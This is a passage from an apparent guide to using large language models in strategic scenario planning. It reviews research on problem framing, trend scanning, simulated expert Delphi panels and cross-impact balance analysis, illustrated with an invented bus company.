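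Three management researchers then answered Gemini's questions, and Gemini gave its advice after receiving their answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the advice on how well it respected the stated constraints, and the score rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. Some improvement was to be expected, since clear constraints are easier to follow than vague ones, and in the paper's worked example Gemini recommended the same option before and after. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can ask for missing facts, but because the firms were fictional, it did not test whether real managers would answer frankly.

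A model may also fail to object when the question is wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models a scenario about a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide, and defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged this goal, and the other three worked towards it. This was one scenario, and newer models have since replaced all four, but planners would still be wise to ask an LLM explicitly what is wrong with their framing.

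It also matters when people consult the LLM. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. Students came up with more options when an LLM helped them, but those who had its help while formulating the problem produced a less focused set. Focus did not suffer when the LLM helped only with generating and evaluating ideas. The authors suggest that the LLM's early contributions anchored the students' later thinking. Managers who know their own company may be harder to sway than students, but the bus company's directors can easily reduce the risk by writing down their own framing before they see the LLM's.

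### Whether documents and interviews close the gap

Giving an LLM more background may not change its advice much. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven LLMs to choose between opposing strategies, such as offering a distinctive product or competing on cost. On most of the choices, the models favoured the same fashionable answer. In more than 15,000 further trials with GPT-5, the researchers added descriptions of the company, some detailed. This changed the share of biased answers by only 11% on average, and sometimes increased it. An LLM with this bias might suggest a grand question about mobility to the bus company, whatever the company's papers contained.

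However, the researchers described types of organisation, such as a technology start-up or a bank, rather than supplying a real firm's board minutes and interviews. They also did not establish which strategy was right in each case, so a small shift is not always an error. It is still unclear whether an LLM could frame a company's question well from the company's own documents.

Unum's team found many of the assumptions in existing documents, and an LLM with secure access to them could probably have drafted a similar list. Senior managers would still have had to confirm it, since old documents may contain assumptions the company no longer holds.

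At the bus company, the merger talks are the easiest gap to close, because the board can share the papers about them. Without those papers, the LLM might compare sites for a new depot and leave out the neighbour's half-empty one. The directors' disagreement is harder to uncover, since either of them may avoid the subject in a recorded interview, whether a person or an AI asks the questions. Even if the LLM were told about the chair's promise, the board would still have to decide whether to honour it, and until then nobody can say whether the full plan is open.

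To find out what is still missing, the planners can have the LLM draft a framing from the documents and ask each director separately to correct it. They can put factual corrections directly into the next draft. If two directors make conflicting corrections to the same sentence, the board has to settle the disagreement before anyone chooses a key factor.

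## Scanning for trends and choosing the key factors

Once planners have settled the question, they collect material on what could change the answer, group it into candidate factors, and select the few that matter. Machines already do much of the collecting and grouping, and analysing trends was the most common use of AI in the World Economic Forum's survey. Choosing the factors is harder to delegate, because whether a factor matters depends on the decision being made.

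At the invented bus company, an LLM could read ten years of ministry reports, local newspapers and grid operators' plans in an afternoon and return 200 candidate factors. The board can use about ten of them. The LLM may have read nothing about what makes a factor important to this company, such as the plan's reliance on selling the old depot in 2028.

### How text mining works

Text mining means using programs to find patterns in large collections of documents. Planners who want candidate factors from it go through four stages:

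1. Collect documents. Planners choose sources and search terms, and a program downloads whatever matches.
2. Find recurring themes. Older programs do this by counting words. If "battery", "charger" and "range" keep appearing in the same documents, the program treats them as a theme.
3. Merge duplicates. "Driver shortage" and "trouble recruiting drivers" should count as one factor.
4. Rank what is left, for example by how many documents mention each factor or how fast that number is growing.

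The choice of documents limits which trends an AI scan can find. *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) used small LLMs to find themes in 94 documents from UN climate conferences and write policy scenarios about them. The themes included renewable energy and technology transfer, which had long been on governments' agendas. Such documents are unlikely to mention an influence that negotiators have overlooked.

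Kayser and Shala (2020), in *Scenario development using web mining for outlining technology futures*, tried text mining before LLMs were in common use. Their topic was the "quantified self", which means measuring one's own body and habits with devices such as fitness trackers. They found that charts of the main themes greatly reduced the reading and gave people a good starting point for discussing the scenarios' content. People still had to search for projections by hand, but the charts showed them where to look.

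An earlier book chapter, *Generating futures from text*, covers two techniques for the same purpose. Topic modelling groups words that tend to occur together, and concept mapping draws the links between terms. Both helped to define the field and produced material for discussing the influences. But the researchers used each on a different case, so it is hard to tell which works better.

### What language models changed

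Word counts often pick out the obvious. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) reviews 209 papers about using AI to measure a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. When the reviewers sorted the papers into groups, word statistics kept returning "life", "cycle", "assessment" and "environmental", which fit almost every paper. An LLM gave the groups readable titles instead, but such titles can also fail to tell groups apart. One presented "integrating AI" as its group's subject, although every paper in the collection involved AI.

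Programs can now merge factors by meaning as well as by wording. They turn each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group phrases whose numbers are similar. In an example from *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026), the program groups "CPI surge" (a jump in the consumer price index) with "cost-of-living increases", although the phrases share no words. It then labels the group "Consumer Inflation Expectations", the name of the factor nearest the group's centre. That label is slightly wrong, because expected price rises differ from actual ones. The bus company could also lose a useful distinction if a program merged "low pay for drivers" with "shortage of drivers", since one may cause the other.

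In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure of this kind. They looked for weak signals (early, little-noticed signs of something that later becomes important) in the history of 25 topics in AI research. They gathered about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. An LLM read the summary of each paper published up to 2023 and extracted at most two candidate signals, which could be neither a whole field nor a detail of a single paper. A program merged identical candidates, then those whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

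To rank the candidates, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of each year's papers on a topic supported each one. They kept candidates that started out rare, grew until 2023, and in 2024 exceeded their earlier peak by at least 20%. For 2024, they counted papers that cited the candidate's early papers, because researchers often rename an idea as it matures. They excluded survey papers because one survey mentions many ideas and would inflate all their counts.

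The automatic filters left 125 candidates. Two researchers then checked the evidence for each and reduced the list by almost half, to 66.

### The Queensland project

Queensland University of Technology (QUT) reports that a government pilot project using LLMs for foresight cut manual extraction by 95.2%, staff hours by 60 to 70% and costs by about 60%, and produced eight scenarios instead of the traditional four. These figures come from *Outsmarting uncertainty*, QUT's summary for business readers of a 2025 article by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues in *Public Administration Review*.

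QUT attributes the 95.2% figure to "semantic deduplication", which is the merging of items that mean the same thing. If a program reduced 1,000 extracted statements to 48, for example, people would have 95.2% fewer to go through. The figure measures effort but doesn't measure the quality of the list, since it would be the same if the program had merged away an important statement.

QUT does not explain in the summary how the team counted hours or which earlier project it used as a baseline. It links the lower cost partly to hiring fewer consultants, so an organisation that would have used its own staff might save less. The "traditional four" scenarios are a convention rather than the result of a parallel project without AI. Doubling that number may not be an improvement, because Kosow and Gaßner put the useful maximum at four or five.

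A large saving in reading time is believable, since Kayser and Shala found one with much weaker tools. But a planner could not safely assume a 60% saving in a budget on this evidence.

### Risks proposed by LLM agents and by people

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of the risks that machines and people proposed for four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking an assisted death with providers. These are risks of products rather than key factors for a strategy, but the task is similar because both require a list of what might matter before anyone can choose.

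The researchers used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants list the consequences of a development, then the consequences of those, for three rounds. The six participants were simulated by separate instances of GPT-4.1 mini, each given a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "curious". The model then sorted the results into risks and benefits, and another LLM removed duplicates. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences per product, and 27 to 47 distinct risks remained after sorting and removing duplicates.

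For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople worked through the same method online. Each worked alone, and some had AI help. Without AI help, the experts came up with 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople with 14 to 20. With AI help, the experts came up with 23 to 32.

A further 170 experts rated 110 of the risks identified by the agents, and another 120 rated 89 identified by people. The raters did not know how the risks had been produced. They classed 93% of the agents' risks as systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society. For people working without AI, the share was 50% or less in five of six cases. The agents' risks also scored higher for novelty, though only about 2.6 to 3 out of 5. The raters considered people's risks more likely and more severe.

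The agents had an advantage on the systemic measure because their instructions included a definition of a systemic consequence from the same EU rules that the raters used. Small differences in scores are also hard to interpret because the scores came from separate groups of raters. Seven senior specialists, who rated risks from both sources, were less generous and classed about 75% of the agents' risks as systemic. They set some aside as too general, such as data breaches, which could happen with any AI product. Because the human participants worked alone, the study does not show how the agents would compare with a good workshop.

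Fröhling and colleagues mainly compare the lists by quality and subject, rather than by how many risks appear on both. Seven specialists read 85 of the agents' risks for three of the products and added 19 of their own, which are the best indication of what the agents missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Another pointed out that a griefbot might take over arranging funerals, which families and religious communities have traditionally done. The specialists also found the agents' list broad, and several said it spared them from starting with a blank page.

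### Well-documented trends crowd out early signs

A program that ranks factors by how often documents mention them favours well-documented ones. An LLM relying only on its training data has a similar bias, because that data covers common subjects far more than rare ones. For the bus company, both would probably return electric vehicles, home working and an ageing population. These may all belong on the list, but the directors already knew about them.

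Running the model again may not broaden the range of factors it suggests. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, the mix of subjects hardly changed between 30 runs, and new risks became scarce after about 20. The agents concentrated on social and legal consequences and proposed no environmental risks, although specialists quickly thought of electronic waste from discarded toys. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same gap in a smaller trial. Newer models may be better, but with any model, planners can reduce such gaps by asking separately for political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors. The people who took part in the study also missed whole categories, naming no political or economic risks.

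Language and geography cause a similar bias. English-language and Western sources make up much of what is easy to collect online, so a count of mentions favours the concerns of the people who wrote those sources. *AI chatbots contribute to global conservation injustices* (Urzedo, Sworna and colleagues, 2024) raises this issue for environmental evidence that chatbots collect and translate.

Asking people does not automatically solve this. A panel of conservation specialists has met every year since 2009 to choose 15 emerging issues that could affect wildlife and habitats. For *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, by Sutherland, Bennett and colleagues, panel members consulted more than 1,700 people, about 20% of them in the Global South. Planners can correct a skewed collection of documents more easily than a skewed network of contacts, by adding sources in local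 languages. The bus company might add village council minutes and passengers' complaints.

LLMs also invent sources. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey worried about made-up content, though the survey did not measure how often it occurs. The risk is greatest when a model answers from memory. If it works from documents planners have supplied, it can attach a quotation to every factor, and an ordinary program can check that the quoted words appear in the documents. A person still needs to read the passage, because a genuine quotation may not support the factor.

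### Why a longer list makes selection harder

LLMs can produce candidate trends quickly, but people need time to assess each one. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe a careful selection process. The panel of 26 began with 96 issues, and each member scored 88 of them from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact, making 2,288 scores before any discussion. The organisers gave members the list in three different orders so that the same issues would not always come last, when people were tired. The panel then took 35 issues to a workshop, after members had looked into several that they had not proposed themselves. They discussed each issue, scored it again and published the top 15.

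If an LLM had supplied 1,000 candidates, the first round alone would have required 26,000 scores. People are likely to read the top of such a list and skim the rest. The ranking then determines which factors are chosen, even if everyone believes that people chose them. If the bus company's directors look only at the first 20 of 200 factors, the LLM's ranking has in effect excluded the other 180.

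Duplicates also do more damage in a long list. In the 2024 scan, three of the top 15 issues concerned hydrogen. The panel noticed and voted to combine them, which made room for the issues ranked 16th and 17th. A board that missed such an overlap might build its scenarios on three versions of the same factor.

To avoid favoring well-documented trends, the conservation panel removes most issues that more than about half its members have heard of. Scenario planners can't copy this rule, because a familiar factor may still decide whether a strategy works. The bus company already knows about electricity prices, for example, but they could still ruin the case for 60 electric buses.

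A better rule for scenario planning is to imagine each factor turning out in two very different ways and ask whether the board would prefer a different option in each case. A five-year delay to the grid connection would probably change the board's choice, while the popularity of electric scooters in the city might not. An LLM could apply this rule to all 200 factors, give a reason for each and propose a shortlist of 30. The directors would choose from the shortlist, and somebody who knows the company should read a random sample of the rejected factors. If even one or two of those matter, the shortlist is not safe to use.

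### How to test a list

Planners can test a scanning method on past events by hiding all information after a certain date, asking which factors will matter, and comparing the answers with what happened. Zhou and colleagues compiled their 66 weak signals for this kind of test. They gave seven AI systems the name of a topic that had become important by 2024 and asked for at least ten early signals, using only evidence from before 2024. The best system, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, found 18.5% of the signals with its first ten answers, and GPT-5.4 found 14.4%. Many answers were about a related subject, or were much broader or narrower than the real signal.

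The systems did better than these figures show. Two people judged a sample of 100 answers that matched nothing on the reference list. One found 57% of them plausible as weak signals and the other found 49%, so the list was incomplete, or at least narrow. In other ways the test was easier than a real scan. The systems did not have to identify which topic would become important, and some had probably been trained on information about 2024, which the researchers could only instruct them to ignore. The test also covers only AI research, where early signs appear in published papers, while a change in how villagers travel may leave no such record.

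More searching helped only up to a point. One agent found 6.6% of the signals without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches and 10.4% with no limit. Some of that drop could be chance because the test had so few signals, but the result gives planners little reason to assume that a longer search makes a better list.

Another way to test a list is to mix machine and human suggestions and hide which is which, as Sutherland and colleagues did in their 2024 scan. An AI specialist used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Claude model to produce 20 topics, refining the instructions along the way, and two organisers entered five of them. Only four of the 31 panel members knew. One of the five topics reached the workshop, where it ranked 24th out of 37. About two in five of all the issues in the scan got that far, so five topics are too few to show that the AI's suggestions were worse, and the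 models date from 2023. For the 2026 scan, the organisers found that AI had helped to prepare two of the issues. Neither reached the final 15, but the panel examined them more strictly than the others, so this result is even weaker evidence about the quality of AI suggestions.

The bus company could combine the two tests. It would give an LLM only documents from before 2020, ask for the factors that would matter most by 2026, and mix the answers with suggestions from long-serving staff. The directors would then mark which factors had affected the company. The LLM's training data will cover the pandemic and the rise of home working, so its success with those proves little. Local events, such as the closure of a village school or a rival's withdrawal from the commuter route, are a fairer test because the training data is much less likely to include them. If the LLM missed most of these and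 the staff named them, the company should collect more local material and interview its drivers before trusting a list of factors that runs to 2045.

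## Developing projections for each factor

Planners write two to four projections for each key factor. These should differ clearly, cover the range of outcomes that could change the decision, and come with reasons. An LLM can draft them in minutes. In tests so far, panels of simulated experts have often come fairly close to the average opinion of real experts, but they disagree with each other much less, which matters because planners get many of their alternative projections from disagreement.

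### Why extending a trend gives only one projection

Suppose the invented bus company carries 10 million passengers in 2026 and the number has been growing by 1% a year. Extending that trend gives about 12.1 million in 2045, which could reasonably be one projection. To get a different projection, someone has to suppose that conditions change, for example that the regional government stops paying for the village routes, and work out what would follow.

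An LLM can extend the ridership trend. It can also suggest how ridership might collapse or double here, because its training data include accounts of places where that happened.

### Repairing a poor set

Varying only the growth rate can produce projections that are too similar to test a plan. Growth of 0%, 1% and 2% a year gives 10, 12.1 and 14.6 million passengers. Suppose the full plan, with 60 electric buses and a new depot, pays for itself above 9 million passengers. It then succeeds under all three projections, so the planner can't use them to test it. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" make this mistake easy. Simulated experts use them too, as in the German energy panel described in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026).

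To repair the set, the planners can ask what could push ridership below 9 million, and what could change who travels and when.

| Factor | Poor projections for 2045 | Repaired projections for 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridership | 10, 12.1 or 14.6 million passengers | 7 million, because most commuters have left; 12 million, with today's mix of passengers; 12 million, but spread evenly over the day; 18 million, mostly at rush hour |
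| Car restrictions | The city charges drivers a little, a moderate amount or a lot | The city has never charged drivers; it has charged them since 2032; it introduced a charge in 2032 and abolished it four years later |
| Crowding | Buses are slightly, fairly or very crowded | Passengers accept standing, as they do now; many refuse to board a full bus; the law forbids standing on rural roads |

Two of the repaired ridership projections have the same total but would require different numbers of buses, because a company buys enough buses for its busiest hour. The abolished charge is useful to consider because it creates a problem for the company, which might have bought buses for commuters who then went back to their cars.

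The planners also had to redefine crowding, because how full the buses are depends partly on how many the company decides to buy. They redefined it as the level of crowding that passengers and the law will accept, which is largely outside the company's control.

Each projection needs at least one believable cause, and preferably several. Bus ridership might be high because the city charges drivers, fuel becomes expensive or a railway line closes. If the planners defined high ridership to include the charge, they would be assuming that the two go together before anyone had judged whether they do.

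An LLM could make most of these repairs if the planners gave it the 9 million figure and asked for a different cause behind each projection. The figure has to come from the company's own accounts.

### How the Delphi method works

Experts can develop projections through desk research or in a workshop, but in a meeting people may follow the majority or cling to a view they have stated in public. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid such effects. It usually has four steps:

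1. Planners send each expert the same questions and background material.
2. The experts answer separately and give their reasons.
3. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, including the main arguments for high and low values.
4. The experts revise or defend their answers. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

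At the bus company, anonymity might encourage the operations and finance directors to say what they really expect of the village routes, a subject both avoid in meetings.

The Delphi method is slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Some panels have had more than 100 members, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that summarising so many comments is a heavy burden on facilitators and can introduce bias.

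Many Delphi studies aim for consensus. *AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) defines consensus as answers that stay stable between rounds, even if a minority still disagrees. A stable disagreement is useful to scenario planners. If 12 experts expect 12 million passengers and three still expect 7 million, with good reasons, the planners have two projections. Averaging the answers would give 11 million, which none of the experts expects.

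### ChatGPT as an added expert, a clone and a rater

*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a human panel that the same researchers had run in 2021. The panel's 20 experts, including architects, futurologists and science fiction authors, rated 23 short descriptions of the office 10 to 15 years ahead, from -2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely). In one, people held team meetings in self-driving cars on the way to work. The researchers called these descriptions scenarios, but many are closer to single projections.

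In 2023 the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same descriptions, each time as an expert in one panel member's field. Its average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the experts' averages, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two averages fell on the same side of neutral for 18 of the 23 descriptions. But the simulated experts largely agreed with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings for a description, a measure of spread, averaged 0.47, compared with 1.13 for the human experts. The simulated experts chose "very unlikely" once in 420 ratings, while the human experts chose it 41 times. Telling GPT-4 more about the study lowered the correlation to 0.45.

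The researchers also tried to clone each expert by giving GPT-4 the person's name, position and years of experience, and telling it to draw on anything the person had published. The correlation between individual experts and their clones was only 0.11.

GPT-4 did better at suggesting alternatives. It wrote three variations on each of ten descriptions. Two researchers rated the 30 variations, and both considered eight at least innovative, including two they considered very innovative. The human experts commented less often and more briefly than GPT-4, but they were more likely to challenge an assumption. In response to a description of young workers rejecting digital media, an expert in office planning objected that people will always use the latest technology. GPT-4 called the idea interesting and listed some difficulties.

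Mueller and colleagues could compare GPT-4 only with other opinions, because the projected period is still in the future. Their results support using an LLM as an extra source of ideas, but a planner who relied on GPT-4's ratings alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

### A Delphi study with no people

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) went further and used GPT-4o mini for every role. One agent acted as facilitator, and either 5 or 15 others answered as experts with randomly assigned nationalities, education and fields. They discussed the future of generative AI for five rounds. The main human contribution to the discussion was the opening questions, which the researchers wrote.

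The study had no human panel for comparison, so the only check was to repeat it. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic inequality in 11, and sustainability in three, all of which used 15 agents. The repeated runs show that the model returns to the same themes, but not that experts would have chosen them. The answers were also mostly positive about AI, and the model's knowledge was more than a year out of date in a fast-moving field.

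Much of the output consisted of recommendations, such as "AI embassies" where countries could settle disputes. A planner would still have had to turn these into alternative states of a factor.

Nóbrega and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as well-known thinkers, such as the economist Thomas Piketty, and asked one of the people it imitated to check his simulated answers. He agreed with 85% of them. This is weak evidence, because he was only one person and he judged the simulated answers instead of giving his own independently. It is easier to agree with a sensible answer than to come up with the same one, and the clones in 2023 failed the harder test of matching answers given independently.

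### Newer comparisons with real experts

Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all available in mid-2024. In the original study, 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology by 2030. Each model answered every question five times at each of three randomness settings. The models saw no feedback, so the study tested repeated answers rather than a full Delphi process.

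The human experts disagreed on 39 questions. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o gave consistent answers to all 39. A planner using only GPT-4o would therefore have seen one answer where the experts gave several, and these are the questions most likely to need more than one projection. GPT-4o's median rating matched the experts' on at most 47% of the questions, even though the models may have been trained on the published results. Pantanowitz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models were sometimes too optimistic because the literature contains many hopes for AI, while practitioners know the practical obstacles.

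Lorenz and Fritz used newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, to simulate panels of five experts, with feedback between rounds. In one comparison, the panels estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI's help. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

The simulated panels were less reliable over long periods, which scenario planners usually care about. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, both models gave a median of about 65 mm for 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 mm from the human panel. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The human panel is not necessarily right, because some of the gap between it and the models may reflect newer evidence. Giving GPT-5.1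 observations made after 2018 lowered its estimates by 11 to 28%.

Asking one model to play several experts adds little variety to its answers. In a study of ransomware, the answers of different simulated experts on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those of the same expert on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) found a similar pattern on 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Letting GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read one another's forecasts improved accuracy by about 4%, but three copies of the same model did not improve. Planners who use a simulated panel should therefore include several models and keep the first-round answers, because feedback makes later answers more alike.

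Planners could also keep the human panel and let AI help the facilitator. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello (2026) randomly divided 50 specialists and patient representatives into two groups, which rated 28 statements about RNA medicines. After the first round, people revised the disputed statements for one group, and AI revised them for the other, with human approval. The number of agreed statements rose from 20 to 26 in the group with human revisions and from 13 to 24 in the group with AI revisions. The different starting points make it hard to say which revisions were better, and Nello did not measure how much time AI saved.

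Agreement fell slightly on a few AI-revised statements about long-term regulation and public acceptance. In scenario planning that would not necessarily be a failure, because a facilitator who rewords a projection until everyone accepts it may remove what made it worth considering.

### Which parts of a projection need an expert's experience

Mueller and colleagues blamed the clones' failure on tacit knowledge, which the experts had built up over years and never published. But nobody had interviewed the experts to build the clones, so the experiment could not distinguish knowledge the experts couldn't put into words from knowledge they could have shared if asked. The researchers also did not report how closely the experts would match their own ratings if asked again, and that consistency limits how closely any clone could match them.

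A much larger test shows how much a personal record can help. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play individual finance chiefs and predict each one's stated optimism about the US economy, then compared its predictions with 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025. On a subset of these, predictions made with a company profile and web search explained only about 10% of the variation in the answers. Adding the person's earlier answers raised this to 38%.

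Some of what made these people hard to imitate was therefore easy to write down. However, earlier scores may show only that someone is usually cheerful, not why. The model also explained just 7% of the variation in the finance chiefs' expectations for their own companies' revenue growth, a question closer to a business projection.

An expert's projection usually mixes several kinds of knowledge. For example, the bus company's depot manager might predict that, if the city charges drivers, the 7:40 bus from one village will fill up by the third stop and the people waiting there will return to their cars within a month.

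- Published research can support the claim that charging drivers moves some of them onto buses. An LLM can supply this part.
- The company's passenger counts show where the 7:40 fills up. An LLM can use them if it has access.
- The manager remembers that people at the third stop went back to driving after an earlier timetable change. Nobody wrote this down, but an interviewer who asks about past changes can learn it.
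- "Within a month" may rest on a feeling for how quickly passengers lose patience. The manager may be unable to explain it, so an interview might capture the estimate without the skill behind it.

Whether interviews can transfer that skill is still unclear. Graham and colleagues cite research by Park and co-authors in which AI agents built from interviews closely reproduced the interviewees' survey answers, but the answers were about general social attitudes rather than professional judgements.

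The company could test how much of the manager's skill the interview captured by having the LLM predict, with and without the interview, how passengers reacted to past timetable changes at another operator that neither the manager nor the LLM knows about. If the manager still predicted these reactions better than the LLM did with the interview, the interview would not have captured all of the manager's skill.

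Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. They suggested that specialists could improve an LLM's estimates by explaining in plain language what they know. The bus company could therefore let an LLM draft the projections for car restrictions and save the depot manager's time for crowding, where less of the relevant knowledge is published.

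## Judging which projections fit together

Once each key factor has its projections, planners need cross-impact scores and a way to find the combinations that agree with all of them. Computers have found these combinations for decades. *Integrated process and data model for applying scenario technique in requirements engineering* (2017) lists methods that go back to 1985. LLMs can now supply the scores too, but there is little evidence yet on how good their scores are, and a single score can determine whether any scenario remains.

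### The cross-impact balance rule

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the mathematics of a widely used procedure that dates from 2001. Older cross-impact methods asked experts how probable one event was if another occurred. In cross-impact balance analysis, they give cross-impact scores instead. Software then tests each combination in three steps:

1. Take one projection for every factor.
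2. For every projection of a factor, including those not in the combination, add up the scores it receives from the chosen projections of all the other factors.
3. Compare the totals within each factor. The combination is consistent if every chosen projection has the highest total for its factor. Ties are allowed.

In symbols, let C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) be the score that projection k of factor i gives to projection l of factor j, and let z<sub>i</sub> be the projection chosen for factor i. The combination is consistent if, for every factor j and each of its projections l,

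Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l).

Experts should score only direct effects. Suppose car restrictions make buses more crowded only by raising ridership. If experts have already scored the effect of restrictions on ridership and of ridership on crowding, also scoring the effect of restrictions on crowding would count the same effect twice.

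Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations. Only two are consistent. Either everybody is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree with the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both cases, although neither influences the other directly. People can judge such influences one pair at a time but struggle to follow them through a whole group, so the calculation is useful.

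### The bus company's three factors

The invented bus company can try the rule on three factors that are each either low or high: car restrictions, ridership and crowding. Crowding means how full the buses would be at rush hour with today's fleet, so it does not depend on the decision the board still has to make. With a score of +2, a high level of one factor adds 2 to the other factor's high level and subtracts 2 from its low level, while a low level subtracts 2 from the other's high level and adds 2 to its low level. A negative score reverses these effects.

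| Influence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on ridership | +2 | Some drivers switch to the bus |
| Ridership on restrictions | +1 | Voters who use the bus object less to restricting cars |
| Ridership on crowding | +2 | More passengers share the same buses |
| Restrictions on crowding | +1 | The charge is highest at rush hour, so new passengers board the fullest buses |
| Crowding on restrictions | +1 | Full buses strengthen the case for turning car lanes into bus lanes |
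| Crowding on ridership | -1 | Full buses put some passengers off |

Suppose ridership, restrictions and crowding are all high. High ridership receives +2 from restrictions and -1 from crowding, a total of +1, while low ridership receives -2 and +1, a total of -1. High restrictions receive +1 from ridership and +1 from crowding, a total of +2, compared with -2 for low restrictions. High crowding totals +3, compared with -3 for low crowding. Each chosen projection has the highest total for its factor, so the combination is consistent.

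If crowding is low and the other two factors stay high, the combination fails. Crowding's scores come from the other two factors, which have not changed, so high crowding still scores +3 and low crowding scores -3.

The table gives the result for all eight combinations. The last column shows what happens if the planners decide that restrictions have no effect on ridership and score that influence 0.

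| Restrictions | Ridership | Crowding | Contradicted factors, with the score at +2 | Contradicted factors, with the score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | None: consistent | Ridership |
| High | High | Low | Crowding | Crowding |
| High | Low | High | Ridership, crowding | Crowding |
| High | Low | Low | Restrictions, ridership | Restrictions, ridership |
| Low | High | High | Restrictions, ridership | Restrictions, ridership |
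| Low | High | Low | Ridership, crowding | Crowding |
| Low | Low | High | Crowding | Crowding |
| Low | Low | Low | None: consistent | Ridership |

### How one score decides the result

Two of the eight combinations are consistent under the original scores, but none is when 0 replaces +2. High ridership fills the buses, full buses drive passengers away, and no other influence keeps ridership up. Under the changed scores, passenger numbers rise and fall without settling, which a sequence of events could capture better than a single picture of 2045.

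Someone who has read about congestion charges in large cities might reasonably choose +2, while a planner who knows that most local drivers come from villages with two buses a day might reasonably choose 0.

Some scores affect the result more than others. Changing any one of the six by one point leaves the same two scenarios, though if restrictions add only 1 to ridership, both survive by a tie. A two-point change removes them only if restrictions then have no effect on ridership, or if crowding reduces ridership by 3 instead of 1. The company should put most of its effort into these two scores. A computer can run the same check on a table with hundreds of entries in moments.

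Even careful scores are less precise than the arithmetic suggests. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) points out that the scores only rank influences as weaker or stronger, yet the rule adds them as if they were measurements. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the scenarios. But if one panel gives a moderate influence 2 points and another gives it 1, the two panels can get different scenarios even if they rank all the influences the same way. The scenarios therefore reflect one panel's judgement and are not an estimate of how the world works.

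The rule can also discard a future the board needs to consider. Under the original scores, heavy restrictions never occur with low ridership. Yet if the city charged drivers, commuters might work from home instead of taking the bus, and a company that had just bought 60 buses would be in trouble. The rule rejects this combination partly because working from home is not one of the three factors. When the software rejects a future that somebody finds believable, the planners should ask that person why they believe it could happen, since the answer may reveal a missing factor or a poor score.

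### Earlier attempts to fill in the table

Filling in a large table is tedious, so researchers looked for ways to have software complete one that people had started. They used consistency values, which rate how well two projections go together, such as from 1 to 5, regardless of which affects the other. *Consistency accelerator* (2009) presents Dönitz's system for proposing missing values using fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with vague categories such as "fairly consistent". The system infers a missing value from related ones. For example, if heavy restrictions go well with high ridership, and high ridership goes well with crowding, then heavy restrictions probably go well with crowding.

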